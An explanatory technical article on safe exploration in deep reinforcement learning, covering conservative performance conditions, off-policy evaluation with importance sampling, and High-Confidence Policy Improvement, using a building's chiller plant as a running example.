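# Safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning with off-policy evaluation as a safety gate

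## Learning by trial when a working policy already exists

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. To find out which actions work best, it has to try some whose consequences it cannot yet predict. Unlike in a video game, a bad trial in a hospital, a factory or an online shop can harm people or lose money, and these places usually already have a working way of doing things. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can keep learning in such settings.

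One approach uses a safety gate to test each new policy before it runs. The gate estimates the new policy's performance from past operating data, and allows it to run only if total performance, calculated with a deliberately lowered version of that estimate, stays close to what the existing policy would have achieved. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) presents such a gate for learners that use neural networks.

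### A cooling plant as the running example

A large building's chiller plant makes cold water for air conditioning. A rule-based program normally runs it, switching chillers, pumps and cooling towers on and off and setting target temperatures and flow rates. The rules work, but the most efficient combination of settings depends on the weather, the number of people inside and the condition of the equipment, and engineers cannot write a good rule for every case. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials in which DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane let a learning agent choose the settings at two sites, a university and a complex of shops, restaurants and flats. Over three months, the plants used about 9% and 13% less energy under the agent than under Trane's rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement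 Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as evidence from two field experiments, not from a broad rollout, which seems right. The trials did not use the gate described above, but they show the kind of problem for which someone would want one.

The *state* describes the situation at one moment. For the chiller plant, it consists of 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are on, taken every five minutes. The *action* is what the agent does in response, which for the plant is a list of twelve settings, some of them real numbers and some on-off switches. The *reward* is a number that scores the step, and Luo and colleagues used the negative of the energy consumed in those five minutes. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. Trane's rule-based program is the *baseline policy*, the trusted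 policy already in use. A *candidate policy* is a new one that the learner proposes to run next.

An *episode* is one run of interaction from a starting point to an end, and the *horizon* H is the number of steps in it. The real plant never stops, but for illustration let an episode be one day, which makes H = 288. The record of states, actions and rewards from one episode is a *trajectory*. The *value* of a policy is the total reward that it earns in an episode on average:

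J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

E is the expectation over everything that varies by chance, such as the weather, the number of people in the building and any randomness in the policy. One day of low costs therefore proves little. Luo and colleagues had to alternate between the agent and the rules from day to day and compare only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load before they could claim a difference.

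Daoudi and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, because their gate uses a percentage of the baseline's value, and 90% of a negative value, for example, is higher than the value itself. The reward in our example is therefore now the unused part of a fixed energy allowance, scaled so that the baseline has a value of 100 per day. This change doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the total reward an agent can expect from now until the end of the episode if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Unlike the reward for a single step, it accounts for the delayed effects of actions. For example, switching off a chiller at eleven in the morning saves energy immediately, but may leave the building hot and the plant with a heavier load at two. An agent that knew the Q-function of its policy could improve that policy by choosing the action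 with the highest Q in each state.

### What exploration costs

The agent has to estimate the Q-function from experience, and the baseline's records can be poor data for this. Trane's rules are deterministic, so many settings hardly changed in the months of data that Luo and colleagues inherited. Networks trained on those data often ignored the action and predicted energy use from the state alone. Their predictions fitted the record well but were little help in choosing between actions. Learning the effects of other settings required trying them, and the team came to prefer the more varied data that the agent itself had produced.

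Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the central tension of the field as one between exploration, trying unfamiliar actions to learn their consequences, and exploitation, repeating actions known to work. Exploration temporarily lowers performance because most changes to a tuned system make it worse, and the agent cannot tell in advance which ones will. The early phase is the worst because, as Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, uncertainty is greatest then and the agent chooses actions almost at random. They add that effects can be delayed, so an action can look harmless in its own step and still lead to a state from which even the baseline policy would struggle to recover.

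Many learning algorithms come with a proof that they eventually find a good policy, but the proof puts almost no constraint on the policies they run along the way. Theorists usually measure a learner by its regret, the sum over episodes of J(best policy) − J(policy actually run). If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. This can hold even if the learner performs terribly for a month, because the loss from that month is fixed and is averaged over ever more episodes.

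Losses early in learning matter to the building's owner. Suppose the best policy yields 110 units a day and the baseline yields 100, and the learner averages 50 for thirty days before it finds the best policy. It is then 1,500 units behind and, gaining 10 a day, needs another 150 days to catch up with the baseline. The facility managers in the cooling trials expected parity within a few weeks. In Steier's example of a clinical trial, nobody can accept thousands of harmful treatments because the algorithm will converge eventually.

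### What deep reinforcement learning adds

With a handful of states and actions, an agent can store Q in a table. A table doesn't work when each state consists of fifty real-valued measurements, because the same state practically never occurs twice. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which takes the state as input and generalises from the states in its training data to similar ones. A network can represent the Q-function, the policy, or both.

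The deep Q-network, or DQN, is the classic case. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on seven video games from the raw pixels of the screen. The network has one output for each available action, its estimate of Q. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, training moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

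where the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, so an error there can feed into the estimate for the present one. Most of the time DQN takes the action with the highest estimated Q, and with probability ε it takes a random one. Mnih and colleagues started with ε = 1 and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames of play. In the chiller plant that schedule would begin with every setting chosen at random.

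DQN also keeps a *replay memory*, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) from which it draws random samples for training. This lets the network learn from each transition many times, breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive steps, and averages training over many earlier versions of the policy. Replay works only because DQN is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one policy from data that other policies produced. The same property lets a learner use records from the baseline. The replay memory in the Atari experiments held a million frames, and a plant that produces around 300 readings a day would need about nine years to fill it.

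A network cannot have a separate output for every action when the actions are real-valued settings. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced an algorithm for such problems, known as SAC, that trains separate networks for the policy (the actor) and the value estimates (the critic). Like DQN, SAC is off-policy and uses a replay memory. Its objective adds to the reward a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives that look about equally good. Neither DQN nor SAC has a mechanism to keep performance above a minimum level during training. Daoudi and colleagues apply their gate to both.

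### Two meanings of safety

The word "safe" covers two different requirements in this literature. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) includes both in its definition: ensuring "reasonable system performance and/or" respect for safety constraints. The gate addresses performance, requiring that the learner's reward never fall far below the baseline's.

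The other requirement is that a separate signal, usually called cost, must stay within a limit whatever the reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes maximising reward subject to safety constraints as a prevalent approach. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent method of this kind, which switches to a cautious policy mid-episode as soon as the cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the cost to come, reaches the limit. The method allows low reward during learning, but no episode may exceed the cost limit.

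In the cooling plant, a policy can earn a high reward and still be unsafe. The reward measures only energy use, so a plant that never ran would earn the highest possible reward. A candidate that leaves the chillers off on a hot afternoon uses less energy than the baseline, so its value may be 120 against the baseline's 100. A gate that tests only reward will pass it, even though the offices become unbearable. Conversely, a learner that keeps every room comfortable may use more electricity than the old rules for weeks.

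Folding comfort into the reward as a penalty requires somebody to say how many kilowatt-hours a degree of discomfort is worth, though a single test would then cover everything. Luo and colleagues found such penalties very hard to elicit. Their agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, so it predicted each constrained measurement separately and discarded any action whose prediction, with a margin for uncertainty, went over the limit. The agent met the constraints about as often as Trane's rules, which also broke some at times.

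Daoudi and colleagues stress a further difference. Cost constraints apply to the final policy as well as to learning, so the best permitted policy may earn less reward than the best policy overall. The conservative condition restricts only the learning process, and the learner still seeks the policy with the highest reward.

### Estimating a policy's value without running it

To test a candidate before it runs, the gate needs an estimate of J for a policy that has never acted. *Off-policy evaluation* (OPE) is the problem of estimating the value of one policy from data that other policies produced, and those other policies are the *behaviour policies*. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods into three families:

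- Importance sampling reweights the recorded rewards according to how much likelier the candidate was than the behaviour policy to produce them.
- Direct methods fit a model to the data, either of the environment or of the candidate's Q-function (as fitted Q-evaluation does), and compute the candidate's value from that.
- Hybrid methods take a direct estimate and use importance weights to correct its errors.

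Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 off-policy evaluation methods in eight simulated environments and found that no method or family was consistently the most accurate. All of them were less accurate when horizons were long or when the candidate policy differed greatly from the behaviour policy. The second weakness is a problem for a safety gate, because the candidates that differ most from past behaviour are the most important ones to test.

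The general scheme of Daoudi and colleagues begins with the baseline policy alone, which runs and supplies the first data. From then on, every episode goes through five steps:

1. **Propose.** The learning algorithm, which may be DQN, SAC or another, uses the data so far to produce a candidate policy.
2. **Estimate.** An OPE method estimates the candidate's value from the same data. Say the answer is 104 a day, against the baseline's 100.
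3. **Lower the estimate.** The gate subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. If the data say little about the actions that the candidate would take, the allowance ought to be large, and 104 might become 84.
4. **Compare.** The gate adds this pessimistic figure to the corresponding figures for the policies of earlier episodes, and checks whether the sum reaches (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned over the same number of episodes, where α is the fraction of baseline performance that the operator is willing to give up.
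5. **Run.** If the sum is high enough, the candidate runs for the episode; otherwise the baseline does. In both cases the new trajectory joins the data, and the learner uses the enlarged record to propose its next candidate.

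## The condition a new policy must meet before it runs

The comparison that the gate makes before each episode rests on the *conservative condition*, a requirement on the true values of the policies. Write π_l for the policy that runs in episode l and π_b for the baseline. For every k, the first k episodes must satisfy

J(π₁) + J(π₂) + … + J(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) · k · J(π_b)

with high probability. The fraction α, which the operator chooses between 0 and 1, is the *conservative level*. "With high probability" means that the chance of the inequality failing in any episode at all is at most some small number δ, such as 0.05. Nobody knows the true values on the left, so the gate puts a lower bound in place of each. If all the bounds hold and their sum reaches the right-hand side, the sum of the true values reaches it too.

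### From web pages to policies

The condition comes from research on *multi-armed bandits*, which are learning problems without states. In each round, the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. The choice does not affect later rounds. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to try new versions of its landing page but cannot lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point, because it needs the cash to operate. The existing page is the default arm, and α, the largest fraction of revenue the company can lose, is 0.1.

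Wu and colleagues base their analysis on the *budget*, which is the total expected reward so far minus the total that the condition requires. Each round with the default arm adds μ₀ to the expected reward but only (1 − α)μ₀ to the required total, so the budget grows by αμ₀. The simplest plan is to play the default arm until the budget covers the worst losses that learning could bring, and then learn without restriction. They show that this plan multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀).

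Wu and colleagues' own algorithm, Conservative UCB, instead alternates between exploring and playing the default arm. In each round, it finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound and calculates a lower confidence bound on what the budget would be after playing it. If that lower bound is negative, it plays the default arm. Otherwise, it plays the arm it found. This caution increases the regret by an amount that grows with the number of arms and with 1/(αμ₀), and Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

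*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measures how much regret the same kind of condition adds for learners that offer two items at a time and learn from preferences. In one test, the conservative learner had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained one, while always using the baseline had 3.5 times the regret of the conservative learner. In another, the conservative learner had 2.69 times the regret of the unconstrained one, but the unconstrained learner began at 86% of baseline performance on average and stayed below the permitted level for about 190 rounds.

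*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extended the condition to problems in which the available actions change from round to round. Garcelon and colleagues then brought it to *tabular* reinforcement learning, where the states and actions are few enough to list. They rejected a rule that the rewards actually received so far must, at every step, total at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have received. They call this "impossible to achieve" because even the best policy can have bad luck. For example, a policy that averages 110 a day may earn 80 on its first day, when the baseline would have earned 100. Allowing for bad luck would mean permitting an extra shortfall in total reward that grows with the square root of the number of steps.

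This impossibility holds only if the baseline's rewards are also random. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) imposes a condition on rewards actually received, but assumes a default arm that gives a known constant reward. Wu and colleagues do the same in one of their settings. Their learner tries another arm only if the rewards already received would still meet the condition if that arm gave nothing. A chiller plant has no such default arm, because the performance of its rules also varies from day to day.

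Taking an expectation removes the effect of luck. Garcelon and colleagues take the sequence of policies as it happened and average only over what the environment might do under each one. They do not average over what the learning algorithm might have done, because that would require many complete runs of the learning process and the operator has only one. When every episode has a fixed length, their expectation is the sum of J values above.

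Episodes also make the budget reliable. In a process that never restarts, the learner may steer the system into a state that the baseline alone would never have reached, and returning to the baseline may then add nothing to the budget. Garcelon and colleagues' version for fixed-length episodes allows any starting state and compares both policies from that state. In the cooling plant, if yesterday's candidate left heat in the building, today's candidate would face a lower standard, because the baseline would also be evaluated from the warmer starting state.

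### What the budget allows

Take a baseline worth 100 a day and α = 0.1. After m days of the baseline, the learner has earned 100m and needs 90(m + 1) by the end of the next day. A candidate may run if its lower bound is at least

90(m + 1) − 100m = 100 · (0.9 − 0.1m)

| Baseline days so far | Budget | Lower bound the next candidate needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 10 | 80 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 |
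| 9 | 90 | 0 |

The candidate from the previous section, with an estimate of 104 lowered to 84, can run after one day of the baseline. The gate then records 84, which leaves a budget of 4. If the candidate's true value is 104, the real budget is 24. Re-evaluating earlier policies with better data can recover some of this difference. Garcelon and colleagues do this at each episode in some of their experiments, but their proof does not cover it.

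After nine days of the baseline, the required lower bound is zero. Since rewards cannot be negative, any policy then passes, however bad, even with no data about it. A learner that alternates nine days of the baseline with one day of earning nothing averages 90 per day and satisfies the condition indefinitely. After ninety days of the baseline, it could earn nothing for ten days in a row.

The condition limits the average loss but not the loss in the worst episode. A cumulative floor suits quantities like revenue or an energy bill, where one owner bears all the losses and collects all the gains. The company in Wu and colleagues' example, for instance, wanted to protect its total revenue. The operator should still decide whether the business could survive the worst day that a full budget would permit. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (2021) describes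 a looser version that checks the condition only at regular checkpoints, so the total may fall below the floor between them.

The loss that α allows also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose the baseline uses 900 units of energy a day and the reward is the unused part of an allowance. With an allowance of 1,000, the baseline's value is 100, and α = 0.1 lets the learner use 10 extra units a day on average. With an allowance of 1,900, the value is 1,000, and the same α allows 100 extra units. The larger allowance makes it easier to keep rewards nonnegative, which the method requires, but weakens the protection. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the expected loss relative to a baseline to an absolute amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Moving the zero does not affect this limit.

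### A floor for each policy, and a limit within each episode

A stricter condition requires every policy that runs to have a value of at least a fixed number γ. In the cooling plant with γ = 90, nine good days would no longer allow the learner to run a very bad policy on the tenth. High-Confidence Policy Improvement, the subject of the next section, uses a fixed minimum. A similar condition in bandit research requires the expected reward of each action to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) imposes this requirement, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) still uses it.

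When every episode must meet a minimum expected return γ, high returns in earlier episodes can't offset a low one later. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduces StepMix, which follows the exploring policy with probability ρ at each step and the baseline policy otherwise. When data is scarce, only mixtures close to the baseline have a lower bound on expected return above γ. As more data tightens the bounds, StepMix increases ρ. The algorithm needs to know γ, which must be below the baseline's expected return, but it doesn't need to know that return.

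In theory, the stricter floor adds surprisingly little regret. Li and colleagues prove that regret grows at the same rate as for an unrestricted learner, plus an added term. With a baseline of 100, a best policy of 110 and a floor of 90, that term is about twice the corresponding term for a cumulative condition, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The per-episode floor γ limits a policy's expected return, so Li and colleagues claim too much when they argue that such a floor has a physical meaning, such as ensuring that a robot comes to no harm while it learns to walk. A policy that gets a return of 100 nine times out of ten, but destroys the robot and gets 0 the tenth time, has a value of 90. A fixed floor suits an operator who runs each policy on many customers at once, or for weeks at a time, because the average then describes what the policy delivers.

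Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, start from cases where each episode is a different person. A patient who receives a bad treatment gains nothing from the good treatment of the previous nine. They point out that existing conservative algorithms do concentrate their exploration in single episodes, since that is how they spend a budget. Their own condition applies at every step of every episode. Let V(s) be the reward that the baseline would still earn from state s, and Q(s, a) the reward if the agent first takes action a and then follows the baseline. The sum over all steps so far in the episode must satisfy

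Σ max{V(s) − Q(s, a), 0} ≤ η

Xu and colleagues call the left side the *reward deficit* and η the exploration budget, which starts afresh in each episode. If the first action in an episode earns 4 less reward than the baseline, the deficit is 4. If the next action earns 5 more than the baseline, the deficit stays at 4, because the maximum counts gains as zero, so later gains can't offset earlier losses in the same episode.

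The algorithm also rebuilds the baseline in this condition after each episode, using all data so far and deliberately low estimates of value. Once the data show that some treatment works well, the learner must use that treatment or one that is only slightly worse, even if the original rules were much worse.

To enforce the limit, the algorithm keeps a pessimistic count of the deficit and returns control to the baseline as soon as the count exceeds η/2. To also learn about states that occur late in an episode, it stores the state in which it stopped exploring. In later episodes it follows the baseline until that state occurs again, then resumes exploring from there. The pieces explored in several episodes eventually add up to one full episode of exploration, which Xu and colleagues call a meta-episode.

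The proof that this works needs two strong assumptions. One is that no single action can do more than η/2 of harm, since otherwise even one trial could break the limit. The other is that every policy can get from any state to any other within half an episode, on average. Taken literally, the first assumption rules out a fatal dose, and the second rules out death, since no treatment can bring a patient back. Xu and colleagues test the method in medical simulations, but the guarantee applies only where harm is small and reversible. Where the assumptions are reasonable, as in teaching, for instance, this condition protects individuals best of the three.

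### When the baseline's value is unknown

So far we have assumed that the baseline is worth exactly 100. Garcelon and colleagues justify treating the value as known by noting that a company has historical data on the policy it already runs. If the value is uncertain, Daoudi and colleagues replace J(π_b) on the right-hand side with an upper bound, so the learner has to meet the highest standard the data allow. On the left-hand side, past days on which the baseline ran count only at their lower bound.

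This double caution can cause long delays. Suppose the data place the baseline's value between 95 and 105. Each baseline day adds 95 to the left side and 0.9 · 105 = 94.5 to the right, so the budget grows by 0.5 a day instead of 10. The candidate with a lower bound of 84 now has to wait 21 days instead of one. If the range is 94 to 106, the right side grows faster than the left, so each baseline day shrinks the recorded budget, and this candidate cannot run until more data narrow the range. Garcelon and colleagues, who also use opposite bounds for the baseline, call their approach "very pessimistic" and expect that better ones exist.

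Wu and colleagues have a better method for bandits when the baseline's reward is unknown. Because that reward appears on both sides of the condition, they combine its terms before applying a bound. After m baseline days, the budget contains the baseline's reward multiplied by (0.1m − 0.9), and while this factor is negative, the upper bound is the cautious choice. With an upper bound of 105, the next candidate needs 105 · (0.9 − 0.1m), which is 84 after one day, so it passes immediately. In their analysis, not knowing the baseline's reward raises one constant in the regret bound from 6 to 7, and in their simulations it made a relatively small difference. The same algebra works for policies when every episode starts from the same state, although the formula of Daoudi and colleagues does not use it.

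### Checking a policy against plausible models

Garcelon and colleagues compute the gate's lower bounds with an algorithm called CUCBVI, a conservative version of UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). For every state and action, the algorithm counts how often each next state followed, averages the rewards, and puts a confidence interval around each estimate. The intervals narrow with the square root of the number of trials, so an action tried 4 times has an interval ten times as wide as one tried 400 times. Every model of the environment that fits inside the intervals is plausible, and with high probability the true environment is one of them.

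CUCBVI uses this set twice. To choose a candidate, it looks for the policy and plausible model that together give the highest value. That favours actions with wide intervals, which might turn out to be very good, and so the learner explores. To check the candidate, it asks how badly the same policy could do in a plausible model. The calculation runs backwards from the last step of the episode:

v_h(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [ r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + Σ_s′ p̂(s′|s, a) · v_{h+1}(s′) ]

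Here r̂ and p̂ are the estimated rewards and transition probabilities at step h, v after the last step is zero, and b is a penalty for uncertainty that shrinks as the number of trials grows. The value at the first step, v₁, is the lower bound on J. CUCBVI adds v₁ to the recorded bounds of earlier candidates and the known value of each baseline episode, then checks the total against the conservative condition. An untried action raises a policy's value in the optimistic calculation and lowers it in the pessimistic one, so early in learning the candidates that the algorithm ranks highest are the least likely to pass, until baseline episodes have built up a budget.

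Garcelon and colleagues tested the finite-horizon method on a three-by-four grid with a pit, using α = 0.05 and a baseline that walks around the pit. Ordinary UCBVI violated the condition 83% of the time in the first 300 episodes. In a maintenance problem without episodes, an ordinary learner violated the condition 53% of the time in the initial phase and caused several complete system failures, while a related conservative algorithm never violated it.

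They also prove that the number of episodes in which CUCBVI falls back on the baseline grows only logarithmically, but the constants are enormous. With the figures for the small grid, the bound on the extra regret is in the billions, for an experiment of about 3,000 episodes worth at most 10 each. The proof shows how this regret grows in the long run, but it doesn't usefully predict how long an operator would have to wait.

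A larger obstacle is that the table depends on repeated visits to the same states. In the cooling plant, states practically never recur, so the counts would hardly ever rise above one. Daoudi and colleagues note that provably good models are available only for restricted classes of problems. Algorithms that learn Q-values without a model don't solve this, because their bounds concern the best possible policy, and the gate needs a bound for whichever policy the learner proposes. Importance sampling can provide such a bound directly from recorded trajectories.

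## A safety test from logged trajectories: High-Confidence Policy Improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a complete safety test on importance sampling. The user sets a minimum performance and an error probability δ. The algorithm returns either a new policy or none, and the probability that it returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ.

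### Reweighting the record

Suppose the cooling plant's old program had picked a slow or fast pump speed every five minutes, with probability 0.5 each, and a candidate would pick slow with probability 0.9. Days with many slow steps would be more common under the candidate than they are in the record, so importance sampling gives them more weight and gives days with many fast steps less.

The right weight follows from the probability of a trajectory τ. Under a policy π, this is

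P(τ|π) = p(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(r₁, s₂|s₁, a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · p(r₂, s₃|s₂, a₂) · …

The factors written p describe the environment, which here means the weather, the building and the machines. Nobody knows them, but they are the same whichever policy runs. If π_c is the candidate and π_b the policy that produced the trajectory, they cancel in the ratio:

w(τ) = P(τ|π_c) / P(τ|π_b) = [π_c(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] · … · [π_c(a_H|s_H) / π_b(a_H|s_H)]

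This ratio is the *importance weight*. Multiplying it by R(τ), the total reward of the trajectory, gives the *importance-weighted return*. Its average over everything that π_b might produce is

Σ P(τ|π_b) · w(τ) · R(τ) = Σ P(τ|π_c) · R(τ) = J(π_c)

The estimate is therefore unbiased, which means it can be too high or too low on any one data set but is right on average. Setting R to 1 in the same sum shows that the average weight is 1.

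The last line holds only if π_b has some chance of producing every trajectory that the candidate can produce. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that otherwise the estimate is too low on average, provided that returns are never negative. A lower bound computed from it is still valid but may be useless. Trane's real rules are deterministic, so a candidate that is sure to choose a different setting at some point in the day gets a weight of zero on every recorded day, and its estimate is zero however good it is. To test such a candidate, the operator would first have to run a randomised version of the rules, which is a form of exploration.

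The condition that returns are never negative also matters. Without it, the trajectories missing from the logs might be the ones with negative returns, and the estimate would then be too high.

### How the variance grows with the horizon

In the pump example, each slow step multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each fast step by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average factor is 1, and the average of its square, the second moment, is

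0.5 · 1.8² + 0.5 · 0.2² = 1.64

The choices at different steps are independent, so the second moment of the whole weight is 1.64 raised to the power of the number of steps. The right-hand column of the table gives the number of trajectories needed to estimate the average weight, whose true value is 1, with a standard error of 0.1.

| Steps per episode | Second moment of the weight | Trajectories needed |
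|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 64 |
| 10 | 141 | 14,000 |
| 50 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 5.5 × 10¹² |
| 288 | about 10⁶² | about 10⁶⁴ |

In a typical run of 50 steps, the random program picks slow about 25 times, which gives a weight of around 10⁻¹¹. The candidate would pick slow about 45 times. The random program picks slow at least 45 times in only about two of every billion runs, yet those runs account for more than half of the total weight. An operator with a few thousand runs will almost certainly have none of them and compute an estimate near zero. The estimator is unbiased only because extremely rare data sets would produce an enormous overestimate.

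The same pattern appears in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Thomas and colleagues collected 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The importance-weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, although the largest possible value was over a billion.

Weighting each reward separately reduces the variance. An action cannot change earlier rewards, so each reward needs only the factors up to its own time step. The estimate remains unbiased. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, use this per-step version in most of their applications at Adobe. Rewards late in the episode are still weighted by almost the full product of factors, so long horizons remain a problem.

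### Three ways to compute a lower bound

Hoeffding's inequality is the textbook way to turn these estimates into a lower bound. It takes their average and subtracts an amount proportional to the largest value that could occur. For the Mountain Car data, it gives a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, which is uninformative because the quantity being bounded lies between 0 and 1.

Thomas and colleagues solve this by capping every importance-weighted return at a threshold c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on J. With n trajectories, Ȳ for the average of the capped returns and V for their sample variance, the bound is

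Ȳ − √(2V · ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The formula now depends on the cap c instead of the largest possible return. A high cap makes the last term large, while a low cap greatly reduces the average. For the Mountain Car data, the best cap is around 100, which keeps the last term below 0.01. The proof requires a cap fixed in advance, so Thomas and colleagues choose it with one twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest. The resulting bound is 0.154, close to the sample average of 0.191. The best older inequality they tried gives 0.055.

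This truncated bound is cautious because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. At δ = 0.05 it subtracts 2.7 standard errors plus the term for the cap. Student's t-test subtracts only about 1.6 standard errors when n is large, but it assumes that the average of the importance-weighted returns is normally distributed. This becomes true as n grows, though with a long upper tail n may have to be very large. Until then the t-test is usually too cautious, but it is not guaranteed to err in that direction.

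The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap replaces the normal curve with one built from the data. It draws n returns from the sample with replacement, averages them, and repeats this 2,000 times. It then sorts the averages and takes the one about 5% of the way up as the lower bound, shifting that position to correct for bias and skew. The method assumes that the resampled averages spread out as averages of fresh data would. This assumption can fail when the sample contains none of the rare, heavily weighted trajectories, because resampling cannot add them.

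Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *safe* if it uses the truncated bound and *semi-safe* if it uses either of the other two. They compared the bounds by simulation, drawing between 20 and 2,000 numbers from a skewed gamma distribution and counting how often each supposed 95% lower bound exceeded the true mean. The truncated bound never exceeded it. The t-test's error rate started low and approached 5% as the sample grew, while BCa's stayed around 5%. In a larger repeat for his doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) found that BCa's error rate was slightly above 5%.

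This simulation is a mild test because the standard deviation of that gamma distribution is 0.7 times its mean, whereas the weight in the pump example has a standard deviation of 12 times its mean after only ten steps. The simulation shows that BCa can handle moderate skew, but importance sampling produces much greater skew over long episodes.

All three bounds also assume that the environment will keep behaving as it did when the data were collected, so a bound computed from a plant's July data offers little protection in October if the plant has changed by then. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantees are only approximate when this assumption fails, and mention that companies often retrain advertising policies daily because users change.

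The amount of data the strict bound needs depends on the problem. Thomas and colleagues tested it on a simulator of online advertising, built from a large company's website records, with up to 20 decisions per visitor. The existing policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the candidate 0.086. The 95% lower bound reached 0.077, confirming an improvement, only after 2 million trajectories. Collecting that many was feasible because the website had several hundred thousand visitors a day. A chiller plant that produces one trajectory a day would need about 5,500 years. Thomas later used a form of per-step weighting to confirm an improvement in an advertising problem with 100,000 trajectories, but that is still far more data than a plant can supply.

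*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) rules out the strict bound for robotics for the same reason and presents resampling as an approximate alternative that needs less data.

### Choosing a candidate and testing it

High-Confidence Policy Improvement puts one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set. It uses the training set to pick a single candidate and the test set to compute the candidate's lower bound. If the bound reaches the floor, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the existing policy stays in place.

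Any learning method may supply the candidate, because the validity of the test does not depend on where the candidate came from. This makes the approach attractive for neural networks, whose training provides no useful guarantee. Thomas and colleagues nevertheless recommend a search that takes the test into account. For each policy considered, the search uses the training data to predict the lower bound that the test set will give. It then selects the policy with the highest predicted performance among those predicted to pass, or the one with the highest predicted bound if none are.

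With few trajectories, this search overfits and finds a policy that looks excellent on the training set by chance, then fails the safety test. The remedy is to consider only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, and to choose the new policy's share by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on one part of the training set and checks on another.

Mixing also reduces the variance. In the pump example, a mixture with a 10% share of the candidate picks slow with probability 0.54 instead of 0.9. The second moment falls from 1.64 to 1.0064 per step, and from 5.5 × 10¹⁰ to about 1.4 over 50 steps. Over a full day of 288 steps, it is still only about 6. The operator can now test the policy with a realistic amount of data, but because the policy differs little from the old one, it can bring only a small part of the improvement.

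The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns a bad policy. It does not mean that a returned policy is 95% likely to be good. Thomas gives the example of an algorithm that returns "No Solution Found" 95% of the time and an arbitrary policy otherwise. If the user sets the floor higher than any policy can reach, every policy this algorithm returns is bad, yet the algorithm still meets the guarantee.

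The difference matters early in learning, when most candidates are worse than the baseline. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are just below the floor, each with a 5% chance of passing, and the other 10 are good, each with a 50% chance. On average, 4.5 bad candidates and 5 good ones pass, so nearly half of the policies that run are below the floor.

### Why the test data must stay separate

A simpler algorithm would use all the data to find the policy with the highest lower bound and accept it if that bound reached the floor. Thomas tried this in preliminary experiments and found error rates well above the permitted level. A search through many policies favours those whose performance is overestimated by chance on that data set, and testing the chosen policy on the same data repeats the error.

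Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. If 20 candidates have true values exactly at the floor, each has a 5% chance of a false pass. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing δ by 20 would bring the total back to 5%, though it would widen the allowance in every test. But a search over the weights of a neural network involves far more than 20 policies, and no one can say in advance how many.

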